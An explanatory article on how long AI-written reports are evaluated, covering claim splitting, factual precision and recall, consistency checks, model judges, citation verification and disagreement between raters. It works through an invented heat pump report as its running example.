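# Evaluating long AI-generated texts: checking many facts, testing consistency and handling disagreement between raters

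## What has to be scored in a long text, and why length makes it harder

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write market studies, literature reviews, policy reports and stories that run to many thousands of words. Evaluating such a text means scoring it, so that a reader knows how far to rely on it or a developer knows which of two systems writes better. Much recent evaluation work concerns deep research reports, which are long texts with citations that a model writes after searching the web or the scientific literature.

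An evaluator of a long text has to judge whether its claims are true, whether its parts are consistent (for example, whether the final recommendation agrees with the figures near the start), and whether it covers what the reader needs, at a useful depth and in readable form. A report can cite a source for every sentence and still contradict itself if its sources disagree. It can also be accurate and consistent but barely address what the reader asked.

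BLEU and ROUGE, automatic scores from the early 2000s, count the words and phrases that a text shares with a human-written reference. This is a poor guide to quality when good answers can differ in almost every word. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021) found that copying the question out five times scored higher on ROUGE than one real system and nearly as high as another. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (Xian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found that ROUGE tracked human ratings moderately well on closed factual questions and hardly at all on open-ended ones.

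### An invented report on heat pumps

One example runs throughout, and all of its details, including the figures, are invented. A housing association asks a model whether to replace the gas boilers in its homes with heat pumps, and the model returns a 6,000-word report containing 300 claims.

A *claim* is a statement in the text that someone could judge true or false on its own. "The heat pumps deliver three units of heat for each unit of electricity" is a claim, but "The case for change is compelling" is not a claim in this sense, because nobody could settle whether it is true. Some papers use the term "atomic facts" instead, which *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) uses for short sentences that each contain one piece of information.

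A *verifier* is the person or program that decides whether evidence supports a claim. *Factual precision* is the share of a text's checked claims that have such support:

factual precision = supported claims ÷ checked claims

If a verifier checks all 300 claims in the heat pump report and finds support for 270, factual precision is 270/300, or 0.90. Min and colleagues defined the measure relative to a named source of knowledge, in their case Wikipedia. A claim counts as supported if that source backs it, whether or not the claim is true. Their formula also gives every claim equal weight, which they thought reasonable for short biographies. Equal weighting is much less reasonable for the heat pump report, where a wrong installation cost, on which the whole recommendation may rest, lowers the score as much as a wrong founding date for a manufacturer.

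A model can also raise its factual precision just by writing less. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *DRBench Pro* that factuality checks cannot penalise what a report leaves out. *Factual recall* accounts for these omissions by measuring the share of the facts needed for a complete answer that appear in the text. If a complete answer about heat pumps needs 40 facts and the report has 28 of them, factual recall is 0.70. Somebody has to decide which 40 facts are needed, and that decision is far more open to argument than whether a source supports a sentence.

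A *rater* is a person who scores or compares texts, and a *model judge* is a language model that does the same job. Either may use a *rubric*, a list of criteria such as whether the report gives an installation cost per home or deals with homes too poorly insulated for a heat pump. Rubrics vary widely in size. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 to 39 criteria for each research task, while Huang and colleagues use about 300.

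*Meta-evaluation* is the testing of an evaluation method, usually by comparing its scores with human judgements. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a scoring method) for scientific or research reports. For 12 of these, the developers had compared the benchmark's scores with human ones.

### How the checking grows

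Three hundred claims in 6,000 words is one claim every 20 words, which is about what real reports contain. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) had four AI agents write 1,440 memos of 900 to 1,200 words and found an average of 48 to 63 claims per memo, depending on the agent. The count depends heavily on how finely the text is divided into claims. Min and colleagues extracted roughly one atomic fact from every four words of the biographies they studied, and at that rate the heat pump report would contain about 1,400 facts.

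Whatever the unit, twice the words means about twice the claims to verify. The chance that the text contains an error somewhere rises too. If each of n claims is wrong with the same probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one is wrong is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, that is about 40% for a memo of 50 claims and 95% for the heat pump report's 300 claims.

The memos support the smaller figure. Official company documents contradicted only 1.2% to 1.8% of the claims that Luo and colleagues checked, yet 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim. The formula is only a rough guide, because real errors cluster. It gives about 68% for the share of faulty memos by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but the true share was 37%, and those memos averaged three errors each. One memo on the retailer Home Depot described the growth in comparable sales as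 "not disclosed" in three sections, although the earnings release gave it as 0.8%. So 95% is probably too high for the heat pump report, but it would still be unwise to assume that the report contained no errors.

Checking whether the claims are consistent with each other takes far more work than checking each one separately, because any two might conflict. The 300 claims form 300 × 299 ÷ 2 = 44,850 pairs. At ten seconds a pair, a person would need about 125 hours. If the report doubled to 600 claims, the number of pairs would roughly quadruple, to 179,700. This is why researchers are interested in shortcuts. *LegalWiz* (2025), for example, describes a system for finding contradictions in long legal documents that picks out likely pairs first, to avoid comparing every sentence with every other.

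Even a complete check of the pairs would miss some contradictions. Suppose that the heat pump report contains these claims, each in a different section:

- The average home needs 12,000 kilowatt-hours of heat a year.
- The heat pumps deliver three units of heat for each unit of electricity.
- The average home's heat pump will use 5,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year to supply that home's heat.

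Any two of the three claims can be true together, but all three cannot, since 12,000 divided by three is 4,000. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves more generally that a set of claims can be inconsistent as a whole even when every pair is consistent, and that this can happen with as few as three claims.

The 300 claims in the heat pump report form 4,455,100 triples. At ten seconds each, checking them all would take more than 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work. A conflict can also involve more than three claims, since a cost estimate may rest on a chain of five or ten earlier figures. The 300 claims have about 10⁹⁰ subsets, and checking every subset is infeasible, as He and colleagues point out.

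Nearly all these combinations are harmless. A claim about refrigerants, for example, is very unlikely to contradict one about planning permission. But it is hard to know beforehand which combinations matter, and how close two claims are on the page is only a partial guide. Huang and colleagues looked at where linked facts appeared in 500 reports and found that the supporting sentences were in the same main section about 87% of the time and spread across sections in the remaining cases.

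### Judges tested on short texts

People take a long time to judge the quality of long texts. Experts hired by Hwang and colleagues took 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three reports on one question, and 90 minutes when they also rated relevance, coverage and citations. Model judges are much faster, but most of the evidence that they agree with people comes from short answers.

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares the length of texts in seven earlier benchmarks for model judges with the length of those in its own new collection. It measures length in tokens, the words or parts of words that a model processes. In English, a token averages about three-quarters of a word.

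| Texts to be judged | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|
| Seven earlier judge benchmarks | 94 to 446 |
| New collection, all texts | 9,250 |
| Clinical systematic reviews | 4,764 |
| Deep research reports, Chinese and English | 10,131 |
| Deep research reports, Chinese only | 18,013 |
| Scientific surveys | 28,758 |

A paper with "long-form" in its title may evaluate short texts. The biographies that Min and colleagues scored under that name averaged between 111 and 155 words.

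Some current systems write fewer than 10,000 tokens per report. Across the 16 that Huang and colleagues tested, mean report length ranged from 630 to 8,987 words, and only one system averaged more than the 6,000 words of the heat pump report. OpenAI's o3 Deep Research and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 both averaged about 5,300 words. Even that length, around 7,000 tokens, is more than fifteen times the highest average among the earlier judge benchmarks.

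The gap matters because judging a long text involves tasks that judging a short one does not. Chen and colleagues list overall organisation, consistency between sections, and coverage and depth across several subtopics. A judge can reliably pick the better of two 200-word answers without ever having to notice that the running costs on page 12 assume a different heat demand from the one on page 3. However, length is not the whole explanation, since the judges' accuracy fell with length on only some kinds of text.

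### Why two evaluations of one text differ

Suppose one evaluator gives the heat pump report 8 out of 10 and another gives it 6. One of them may have made an error, they may have examined different parts of the text, or they may reasonably disagree about what counts as good. Each cause calls for a different response.

*Evaluator error* is the familiar problem: a verifier overlooks the table that supports a claim, or a judge mistakes length for substance. Chen and colleagues describe a chemistry question about simulating an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation is uncertain. The answer ran to about 12,000 tokens but gave only a few sentences to the orientation problem, which was the point of the question. A model judge scored it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. In a check of the verification program used by Luo and colleagues, human reviewers examined 200 claims it had marked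 as contradicted and confirmed 188. The number of contradictions the program missed is unclear, because the paper has unfilled placeholders where the results of its audit of "verified" claims should be. Better evidence or a better evaluator can, at least in principle, remove these errors.

With a *different sample*, both evaluators may be right about what they looked at. One checks 50 claims from the opening sections of the heat pump report and the other checks 50 from the end. In the biographies that Min and colleagues studied, facts that came later were more often wrong, so the first evaluator would have reached a kinder verdict. (Those were models of 2022 and 2023, and the pattern may not hold for current ones.)

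Hwang and colleagues ran into this problem by accident. They had asked experts to pick five to eight central claims from each report and check the citations, while the model judge listed its own claims for every section, and the two selections did not match. So they gave 15 researchers a set of 80 claims that the judge had also assessed. Researchers and judge agreed 69% of the time on whether the citations fully supported the claim. The paper presents this as an improvement on the earlier 53% to 63%, but those figures measure agreement on which of two reports had the better-supported claims, so the comparison is loose. The remaining disagreement looks mostly like evaluator error. In 85% of these cases the judge had accepted a claim that the researcher had not, although the researchers had been told to accept a claim only if the sources supported every part of it.

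Two evaluators who read every word and make no mistakes can still disagree because each applies a *different but reasonable standard*. Wu and colleagues give the example of two reports on Japan's market for elderly consumers. One estimates total demand up to 2050 and tests how far the estimate depends on its assumptions. The other divides older people into groups and looks for business opportunities in each. Both do what the task asked, but a finance ministry might well prefer the first and a travel company the second, and further checking would not resolve the disagreement. Experts in the same field also differ in this way. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, one expert's overall rankings mostly followed that person's own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another's mostly followed relevance and how well the citations supported the claims.

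Even the raters themselves can find it hard to tell an error from a difference in standards. Hwang and colleagues asked their experts to reconsider 151 passages where expert and model judge had disagreed about relevance, and showed them the judge's reasoning where it was available. The experts could keep their own answer, switch to the judge's, or call the matter subjective. They kept their own answer only 15% to 17% of the time. Experts assessing questions near their field switched more often, while those who had written the questions, on topics they knew in depth, more often called the difference subjective. A switch is weak evidence that the expert had been wrong, because the only argument the experts were shown was the judge's.

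## Splitting a long text into claims that can be checked

The first step in checking the heat pump report is to turn its 6,000 words into a list of claims. This step is called *decomposition*, and the program that does it, usually a language model following written instructions, is called a *splitter*. The splitter determines which claims the verifier checks and how many claims the final percentage is based on. If the splitter drops a condition or adds a detail, the resulting error lowers the report's score even though the report doesn't contain it.

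### Four steps on one sentence

Suppose that the heat pump report contains this passage:

> The association refurbished the Elm Road estate in 2021. Reassuringly, its 120 homes already have large radiators, and a heat pump would cost £9,000 per home and save the average tenant £150 a year if electricity costs no more than 22p per kilowatt-hour.

Take the second sentence. The splitter first selects the checkable content, which here is everything except "reassuringly", an opinion. It then splits the rest into separate claims, replaces "its" with the name of the estate, and removes any claim that repeats one already on the list. A good result has four claims:

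- The Elm Road estate has 120 homes.
- The homes on the Elm Road estate already have large radiators.
- A heat pump would cost £9,000 per home on the Elm Road estate.
- A heat pump would save the average tenant on the Elm Road estate £150 a year, provided that electricity costs no more than 22p per kilowatt-hour.

The order of the steps varies. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026), the model resolves references before splitting the text, then looks for relationships that the split must preserve, such as cause, comparison and negation. *TriQua* (2026) instructs the model to use the user's question as context but, with rare exceptions, not to extract claims from it.

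A split that is too fine adds claims such as "Elm Road is an estate" and "The homes have radiators", which almost any source would support. If only the £9,000 figure is wrong, the good split gives a factual precision of 3/4, or 0.75. Adding eight trivial claims raises this to 11/12, or 0.92.

Splitting a text can also change its meaning. "A heat pump would save the average tenant £150 a year" leaves out the original condition about the price of electricity. If electricity costs 27p, a verifier may reject that claim, although the report never made it. "The 2021 refurbishment included large radiators" states as fact something the passage only implies.

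Removing duplicates matters more in a long report than in a short answer. The £150 saving might appear in the summary, the costs section and the conclusion, and counting it three times would triple its weight. *Core* (2024) showed that popular measures of factual precision often give high scores to texts that are repetitive or state the obvious, and introduced an add-on that selects the informative claims. An evaluator should still note everywhere the saving appears, in case the figures differ.

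### How much context a claim needs

*Decontextualisation* means rewriting a claim so that a verifier can understand it without the surrounding text. It can add too little or too much. In an example from *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024), a text about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson claims that she won a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. Replacing "she" with "Ann Jansson" adds too little, because a page about a different Ann Jansson might then seem to support the claim. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" is enough to identify her. Adding her date of birth and her club, Hammarby IF, would identify her no more clearly and would make the claim much harder to verify. The verifier would also need evidence of both details, and few documents about her give her birth date.

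Gunjal and Durrett turn this into two criteria. The rewritten claim must mean the same on its own as the original did in context. Among the rewrites that do, the best is the one that the most documents would fully support. Their method asks a model whether a name in the claim could refer to more than one person or thing, and if so adds a distinguishing detail, such as a profession.

They tested it on 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and rested on evidence about the right person. Accuracy was 68.7% with no added context, 76.2% with a plain instruction to add context, 74.7% with their method and 73.4% with a third approach. But when they checked only 25 claims by hand, they themselves judged that 52% of their method's rewrites had about the right amount of context, against 16% for the plain instruction.

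In a separate experiment, a verifier rejected 1.7% to 9.6% of claims only because they contained excess context, with the share depending on the rewriting method. That would be 5 to 29 of the 300 claims in the heat pump report. The true number would probably be lower, because the experiment used artificial evidence designed to expose the problem.

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, argue that people cannot reliably tell whether a claim has enough context just by reading it. "John Smith supports government regulations" seems complete, but if Smith was talking about electric vehicles, a verifier might find that he opposes regulating AI and wrongly reject the claim. They propose writing a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, searching for evidence on both versions and comparing the verdicts. With each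 of the four splitters they tested, about a fifth of claims failed because either the verdict changed or the evidence for the shorter claim did not support the fuller one.

Another option is to keep the claim and its context separate. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) point out in *DnDScore* that splitting removes information and decontextualisation puts it back, so it is unclear which part of the longer claim the verifier should judge. Their verifier judges the short claim and uses the added information only as context.

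### From FActScore to Claimify

FActScore, the 2023 method of Min and colleagues, uses a language model to break each sentence into atomic facts, so that raters don't have to decide, subjectively, whether a sentence is "partly supported". *OpenFActScore* (2025) notes that the method assumes nobody could dispute whether a source supports a fact. This assumption is reasonable for the dates and job titles in a biography, but much less so for a report that makes recommendations.

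*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) describes two further problems with FActScore. The method leaves pronouns unresolved, so a biography of Lanny Flaherty produced a claim about "his" film credits that didn't name him. It also extracts everything, including opinions and hypothetical examples.

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, kept FActScore's instructions almost unchanged and added two steps. A revision step replaces vague references, and a relevance check drops claims not worth checking. Song and colleagues found that the relevance check also dropped some checkable claims, and that the extra steps were slow. With the GPT-4 model of early 2024, 100 claims took 35 minutes when processed one at a time. At that speed, the heat pump report would take 105 minutes.

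Song and colleagues designed VeriScore to extract only verifiable claims. Each claim describes a single event or state, with the details, such as time and place, needed to identify it. The model receives up to three sentences before the one it is splitting and one after, so it can resolve references while extracting claims and needs no revision step. Three raters compared VeriScore's claims with SAFE's on 120 texts and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. However, the comparison's design favoured VeriScore. Song and colleagues told the raters to pick the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is VeriScore's aim, and left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money.

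The density of verifiable claims varies widely with the type of text. VeriScore found 2.31 verifiable claims per sentence when a model continued passages from non-fiction books, but only 0.03 when a model wrote stories. Most fiction therefore contains almost no claims that can be used to measure factual precision.

Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's method, deals with ambiguity. Suppose the heat pump report contains the sentence "Heat pumps and solar panels have cut bills at Elm Road and Park Street." This could mean that both estates have both technologies or that each has one. Earlier splitters ignore the ambiguity or assume that the context resolves it. Claimify asks a model whether readers who saw the context would probably agree on one meaning. If so, it rewrites the sentence to make that meaning explicit. If not, it sets the whole sentence aside, including any parts that were clear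 and checkable. This happened to between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences, depending on the model.

Metropolitansky and Larson compared four splitters on answers from Microsoft's Copilot assistant, using GPT-4o to run them all. DnD is the splitter from *DnDScore*.

| Splitter | Claims extracted | Claims that follow from the text | Checkable information captured | Uncheckable information left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
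| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

Almost all of VeriScore's claims are faithful to the text, but they miss more than 40% of the checkable information. SAFE and DnD capture most of the checkable information, but also most of the opinions. Claimify has the best balance, though its own developers designed the test. The developers reviewed 80 sentences by hand and agreed with 97% of the automatic labels for what each splitter had captured.

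### How the splitter changes the score

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) kept the texts fixed and changed only the splitter. The researchers took biographies of 500 people by each of 12 language models and scored them using seven splitters. Six splitters prompted a language model, and the seventh relied mainly on a parser, a program that analyses grammar. The average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 43.5, depending on the splitter. Average factual precision was 33.0% to 35.3% with the six prompted splitters and 24.1% with the parser-based one.

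The parser scored low partly because it produced bad claims. For example, it turned a mention of "civil rights" into "Rights are civil", which is unlikely to appear in any encyclopaedia. The parser also changed the ranking of the 12 models. GPT-4 came first with every prompted splitter but third with the parser, behind ChatGPT and Alpaca 65B.

Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding any claim that the original sentence does not support. Doing so raised the parser's score only to 27.6%, so such claims explain just part of the gap.

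Medical answers are harder to split than biographies because much of the advice depends on a condition. If a splitter shortens "Stop taking the tablets if the rash spreads" to "Stop taking the tablets", it changes the advice. *MedScore* (2025) adapts the splitting step to medical text and compares the resulting claims with those from the FActScore and VeriScore splitters, using the same verification methods for all three. The choice of verification method also changed the scores greatly, so two scores for medical answers are comparable only if the evaluators used the same splitter and verifier.

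Finer splitting can raise or lower a score, depending partly on how the evaluator combines the verdicts. If the score is the share of claims with support, trivial claims raise it, as in the Elm Road example. Some evaluators instead accept a sentence only if every claim in it passes, so each extra claim gives the verifier another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, independently of one another. An accurate sentence split into 4 claims would fail 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, of the time, rising to about 46% if it were split into 12.

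Magomere and colleagues found results that fit this pattern when they ran several splitters with the same verifier in six test settings, four of which used the every-claim-must-pass rule. They measured performance by macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to supported and unsupported texts. FActScore's instructions produced 22.9 claims per text on average and a score of 65.5, while VeriScore's produced 8.3 claims and a score of 69.8. A splitter that Magomere and colleagues trained partly on the verifier's results produced 8.1 claims and scored 71.8.

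### Testing a splitter

The claims a splitter produces should be faithful to the original sentence and cover all its checkable content, without repetition. Wanner and colleagues illustrate the first two requirements with an invented sentence that describes Charles Babbage as a French mathematician, philosopher and food critic. The claim "Charles Babbage was an engineer" is true of the real Babbage but unfaithful, because it is not in the sentence. If the splitter leaves out the food critic, coverage is incomplete and the verifier will miss one of the sentence's errors.

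Their own test, DecompScore, measures the average number of a splitter's claims per text that the original sentences support. The best splitter scored 42.3 and the worst 20.0. However, a splitter can raise its score by rephrasing the same claim several times.

Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, addresses this with three separate measures. *Completeness* is the estimated probability that the claims, taken together, cover the original text. *Correctness* is the share of claims that follow from it. *Semantic entropy* measures variety. It groups claims together when one follows from another and then calculates

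−Σ P(C) log P(C)

where P(C) is the share of claims in group C. With logarithms to base 2, four unrelated claims score 2. If two of the four are paraphrases of each other, the score falls to 1.5. A splitter that returns a sentence unchanged does well on completeness and correctness but scores zero on entropy.

The measure should also catch some over-splitting. Song and colleagues found that SAFE had split one description of Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. The last claim implies the other three, so all four belong to one group and the entropy is zero.

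The programs that calculate the three measures may be less dependable than the definitions. Huang trained them on synthetic examples. They were right 99% of the time on similar examples but only 72% on MultiNLI, a standard test of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

People have also checked splitters by hand, mostly with reassuring results. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 claims and found one that misrepresented the original text and 13 that needed more context. *VetScore* (2026), which covers veterinary answers, reports faults in 11 of 120 passages. Correcting them changed scores by an average of only 0.006 across the whole sample.

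The number of claims is harder to agree on. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), people and ChatGPT split the same 277 sentences and got different numbers of claims from 66 of them. There may be no right number. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" splits naturally into two claims, but that someone could also extract "California exists". For this reason, their tests don't measure how finely a text is split.

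### Checking whole sentences instead

Some researchers doubt that splitting is worthwhile. *MiniCheck* (2024) compared verdicts on whole claims, which were often full sentences, with verdicts on their parts. Splitting barely changed GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed effects on specialised fact-checking models, but it multiplied time and cost by two to four. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that some verifiers do best on claims that could be split further.

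Whether splitting helps may depend mainly on the evidence the verifier gets. According to *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting helps when each smaller claim comes with evidence chosen for it. When the verifier gets the same evidence for every claim, splitting brings little benefit and can reduce accuracy.

Splitting a sentence can also destroy its point. Song and colleagues cite the claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. Breaking this claim into simple facts loses the connection that makes it worth checking.

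*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, August 2026) splits only complicated sentences. For each checkable sentence, a model lists the pairs of things that the sentence links, and the program treats these links as a graph. If all the links connect and no two things are more than three links apart, the verifier judges the sentence whole. Otherwise it judges each link separately, with the full sentence as context. If the evidence leaves some links undecided, the program combines them into new claims and searches again. The Elm Road sentence would probably count as complicated, since a chain of four links runs from the radiators to the homes, the heat pump, the saving and the electricity price.

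In tests with GPT-4o-mini, ElementCheck treated 37% of sentences as complicated. It checked an average of 17.5 sentences per response, while VeriScore checked 33.6 claims and SAFE 94.0. Wang and colleagues then compared accuracy on 2,468 sentences that both ElementCheck and VeriScore had covered, giving each type of verdict equal weight. With three possible verdicts (supported, refuted and undecided), ElementCheck scored 57.1% and VeriScore 51.8%. With only two (supported and not supported), ElementCheck scored 73.8% and VeriScore 74.4%. ElementCheck therefore makes fewer checks than VeriScore with no clear loss of accuracy, but it is more accurate only when refuted claims must be separated from undecided ones.

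The main loss from checking whole sentences is detail. If the £9,000 installation cost is wrong, a verdict of "not supported" on the Elm Road sentence does not tell the housing association which of its figures to correct. (Whether separate verdicts on each claim actually help human fact-checkers, or just give them more to read, is something that *The Alignment Bottleneck* leaves to future work.)

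The score also depends on whether the text is split into claims or sentences. Suppose the heat pump report's 300 claims come from 150 sentences, and the 30 unsupported claims fall in 30 different sentences. Factual precision is 0.90 by claim but 0.80 by sentence, because only 120 of the 150 sentences are fully supported. A report that scores 0.90 with one method may therefore be no more accurate than one that scores 0.80 with the other.

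## Checking each claim against evidence

Once the heat pump report has been split into 300 claims, a verifier has to find and read evidence for each one, then judge whether the evidence supports the claim. The result depends on where the verifier looks, how much it reads and how the evaluator defines "supported".

### From claim to verdict

To check the claim that the heat pumps deliver three units of heat for each unit of electricity, a verification program first turns it into search queries, such as "heat pump efficiency field trial". It sends these to a search engine or a fixed collection such as Wikipedia. Then it reads either whole documents or *snippets*, the few lines of text that a search engine shows under each link. Finally, a language model compares the claim with the evidence and gives a verdict.

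*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) defines three verdicts for sentences in deep research reports. A sentence is *supported* if sources back every part of it and no equally credible source contradicts any part. It is *contradicted* if a reliable source refutes any part and no equally strong evidence backs that part. It is *inconclusive* if the evidence is missing, weak or in unresolved conflict.

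Evaluators often merge the last two verdicts into "unsupported", which can penalize true claims about local facts. For example, the heat pump report gives the number of homes on the Elm Road estate as 120. If that number appears only in the housing association's records, a web search won't find it, and a true claim will lower the score as much as a false one.

Each step can fail separately. *R2VC* (2026) sorts a fact-checking system's errors by cause. The system may retrieve a page about something else with a similar name, find too little evidence for any verdict, misinterpret good evidence, or assign low confidence to a correct answer. An evaluator who saves the search queries and retrieved passages along with the verdicts can tell these failures apart.

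### Supported by what?

Suppose the report cites a manufacturer's brochure for its efficiency figure of three, and the brochure does give that figure. The cited source supports the claim, but if independent trials in similar homes measured 2.5, the claim is probably false. A true claim can also cite the wrong document. An evaluator therefore has to choose between checking whether the cited source supports the claim, whether any source does, and whether the claim is true given all the evidence.

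Citation checks answer only the first question, often deliberately. *Dr.Credit* (2026) instructs the model judge to use only the supplied sources and to ignore how authoritative they are, so the brochure would earn full marks. Such a check is still useful because it shows whether the cited source contains what the report says it does.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that 3% to 13% of cited web addresses were fabricated. Even when the source is real, it may not fully support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations to real sources in answers to biomedical questions. Of these, 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it, and the rest pointed to the wrong paper.

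Links that a verifier cannot open or use complicate the score. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) checked investment reports by four deep research agents, running on models from 2025, and counted such links separately. The last column below shows the support rate recalculated without them.

| Agent | Cited source supports claim | Claim not in cited source | Link unusable | Support rate without unusable links |
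|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 86.0% | 11.2% | 2.9% | 88% |
| Perplexity | 75.6% | 18.5% | 5.9% | 80% |
| Gemini | 69.6% | 17.3% | 13.1% | 80% |
| Grok | 53.2% | 34.1% | 12.7% | 61% |

Perplexity leads Gemini by six points if unusable links count as failures, but the two tie if they do not. Counting these links as failures is fairer to the reader, who cannot use them either.

For all four agents, claims that depended on a number were supported less often than descriptive ones. A checker can also wrongly accept a number because the same figure appears in the source with a different meaning. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined numbers in papers that AI research agents had written about their own experiments. Of 53 unsupported numbers, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric, run or statistic, so a verifier that only searched for the number would have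 passed them.

Searching beyond the cited source can show whether any source supports the claim, and it also works for claims with no citation. But a single supporting source may be out of date. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues discuss a claim that ADHD medication does not raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. A 2011 study supports it, but later research with longer follow-up found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. A specialist's verdict on the claim depends on how they weigh the two findings.

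A source can also misdescribe another source. In another of their examples, a report said that some researchers had trained a dedicated model for scoring long texts. The cited paper did say so, and the verification program accepted the claim. A human expert then looked up the researchers' own work and found that they had used existing models.

The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (August 2026) reports that no current benchmark checks the whole chain from a claim to its citation, to the passage in the source, to the reliability of the source.

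### SAFE and the crowd workers

The best-known early comparison between a verification program and people tested Google DeepMind's SAFE, which checks each claim with Google searches. According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, SAFE agreed with crowd workers on 72% of about 16,000 facts, and it was right in 76 of a sample of 100 disagreements. It also cost about a twentieth as much as the crowd workers.

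If that sample was typical, SAFE alone was right on about 21% of all the facts (76% of the 28% in dispute), and the crowd workers alone were right on at most 7%. That would make SAFE more accurate than these workers by at least 14 percentage points.

The figures don't show how accurate SAFE was overall, because SAFE and the human annotators could both have been wrong in some of the 72% of cases where they agreed. SAFE's accuracy was about 93% if all the shared verdicts were right, and about 86% if a tenth of them were wrong.

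DeepMind's paper called this performance "superhuman". The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that the word might mean only better than an underpaid crowd worker, a much lower standard than a professional fact-checker.

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) later tested SAFE against more careful raters. Three people with full internet access judged 786 facts from biographies, and SAFE matched their majority verdict 84.5% of the time. FActScore, which looked only at the Wikipedia page about the person, matched it 70.0% of the time. For example, FActScore rejected the true claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* because the page about the actor Lanny Flaherty doesn't mention it, although the film's page does.

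Zhao and colleagues' own method, BAFE, matched the raters 89.3% of the time. It tries a Wikipedia page first and runs a single Google search only if that fails. SAFE runs five searches per fact, but many return the same results, and the snippets often lack the context needed to interpret them. Checking a biography took 29 minutes and cost $0.49 with SAFE, compared with 7 minutes and $0.07 with BAFE. More searches evidently don't always improve the results, but facts about a person's life are far easier to look up than the claims in a research report.

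### Experts working alone

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues tested how well specialists check reports written by deep research systems. They recruited PhD students who had published in fields such as control theory, education and public health. Each student wrote six research questions within their own specialty, and the systems wrote reports to answer them. The student then chose three reports they felt confident checking and judged around 40 claims in each. The sample of claims was weighted towards important claims and likely errors.

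Of the 621 claims in the main test set, 143 were hidden tests with known answers. The researchers had confirmed that 23 were supported. In the other 120, they had planted errors modelled on mistakes that real systems make. In one sentence, they swapped the findings of two cited studies. In another, they changed the frequency of antibiotic resistance genes in soil from about one per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. In a third, they presented one of several influences on language learners' listening scores as the main one. The students knew about the hidden tests and knew that their full pay depended on passing them.

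Working alone, they judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, or 87 of 143.

By design, 84% of the hidden claims were unsupported, so someone who rejected every claim without reading it would have scored 84%. The experts scored lower because they accepted many of the planted errors. They caught between 64 of the 120 errors (53%), if they judged all 23 supported claims correctly, and 87 (73%), if they judged all 23 wrongly, so they missed at least 33.

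But 60.8% is not an estimate of how often an expert is right about an ordinary report, where most claims are supported. Suppose that an expert accepts 95% of supported claims and catches 54% of errors, which would give about the score in the study. On the heat pump report, with 270 supported claims and 30 unsupported ones, the same expert would be right about 91% of the time. They would still miss about 14 of the 30 errors. (This assumes that natural errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, which may not be true.)

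### Auditing disputed verdicts

A benchmark normally treats expert labels as a fixed answer key. If the experts miss this many errors, the benchmark will mark a verifier wrong for correctly catching them. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues therefore propose *Audit-then-Score*, a procedure in which the answer key can change.

The benchmark stores a verdict and a written rationale for each claim. A new verification program, the *challenger*, judges all the claims and submits its own verdict with evidence wherever it disagrees with the stored one. An *auditor*, either a person or another program, compares the two rationales and accepts the change only if the challenger's is stronger. The benchmark's maintainers update the stored verdicts before scoring the challenger against them.

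In the study, the students audited three increasingly strong programs. The students' accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then 85.3% and 90.9%. The number of claims they had to check fell from 621 in the first round to 361, 247 and 182 in the later ones. The initial unaided labelling took about two-thirds of the experts' total time.

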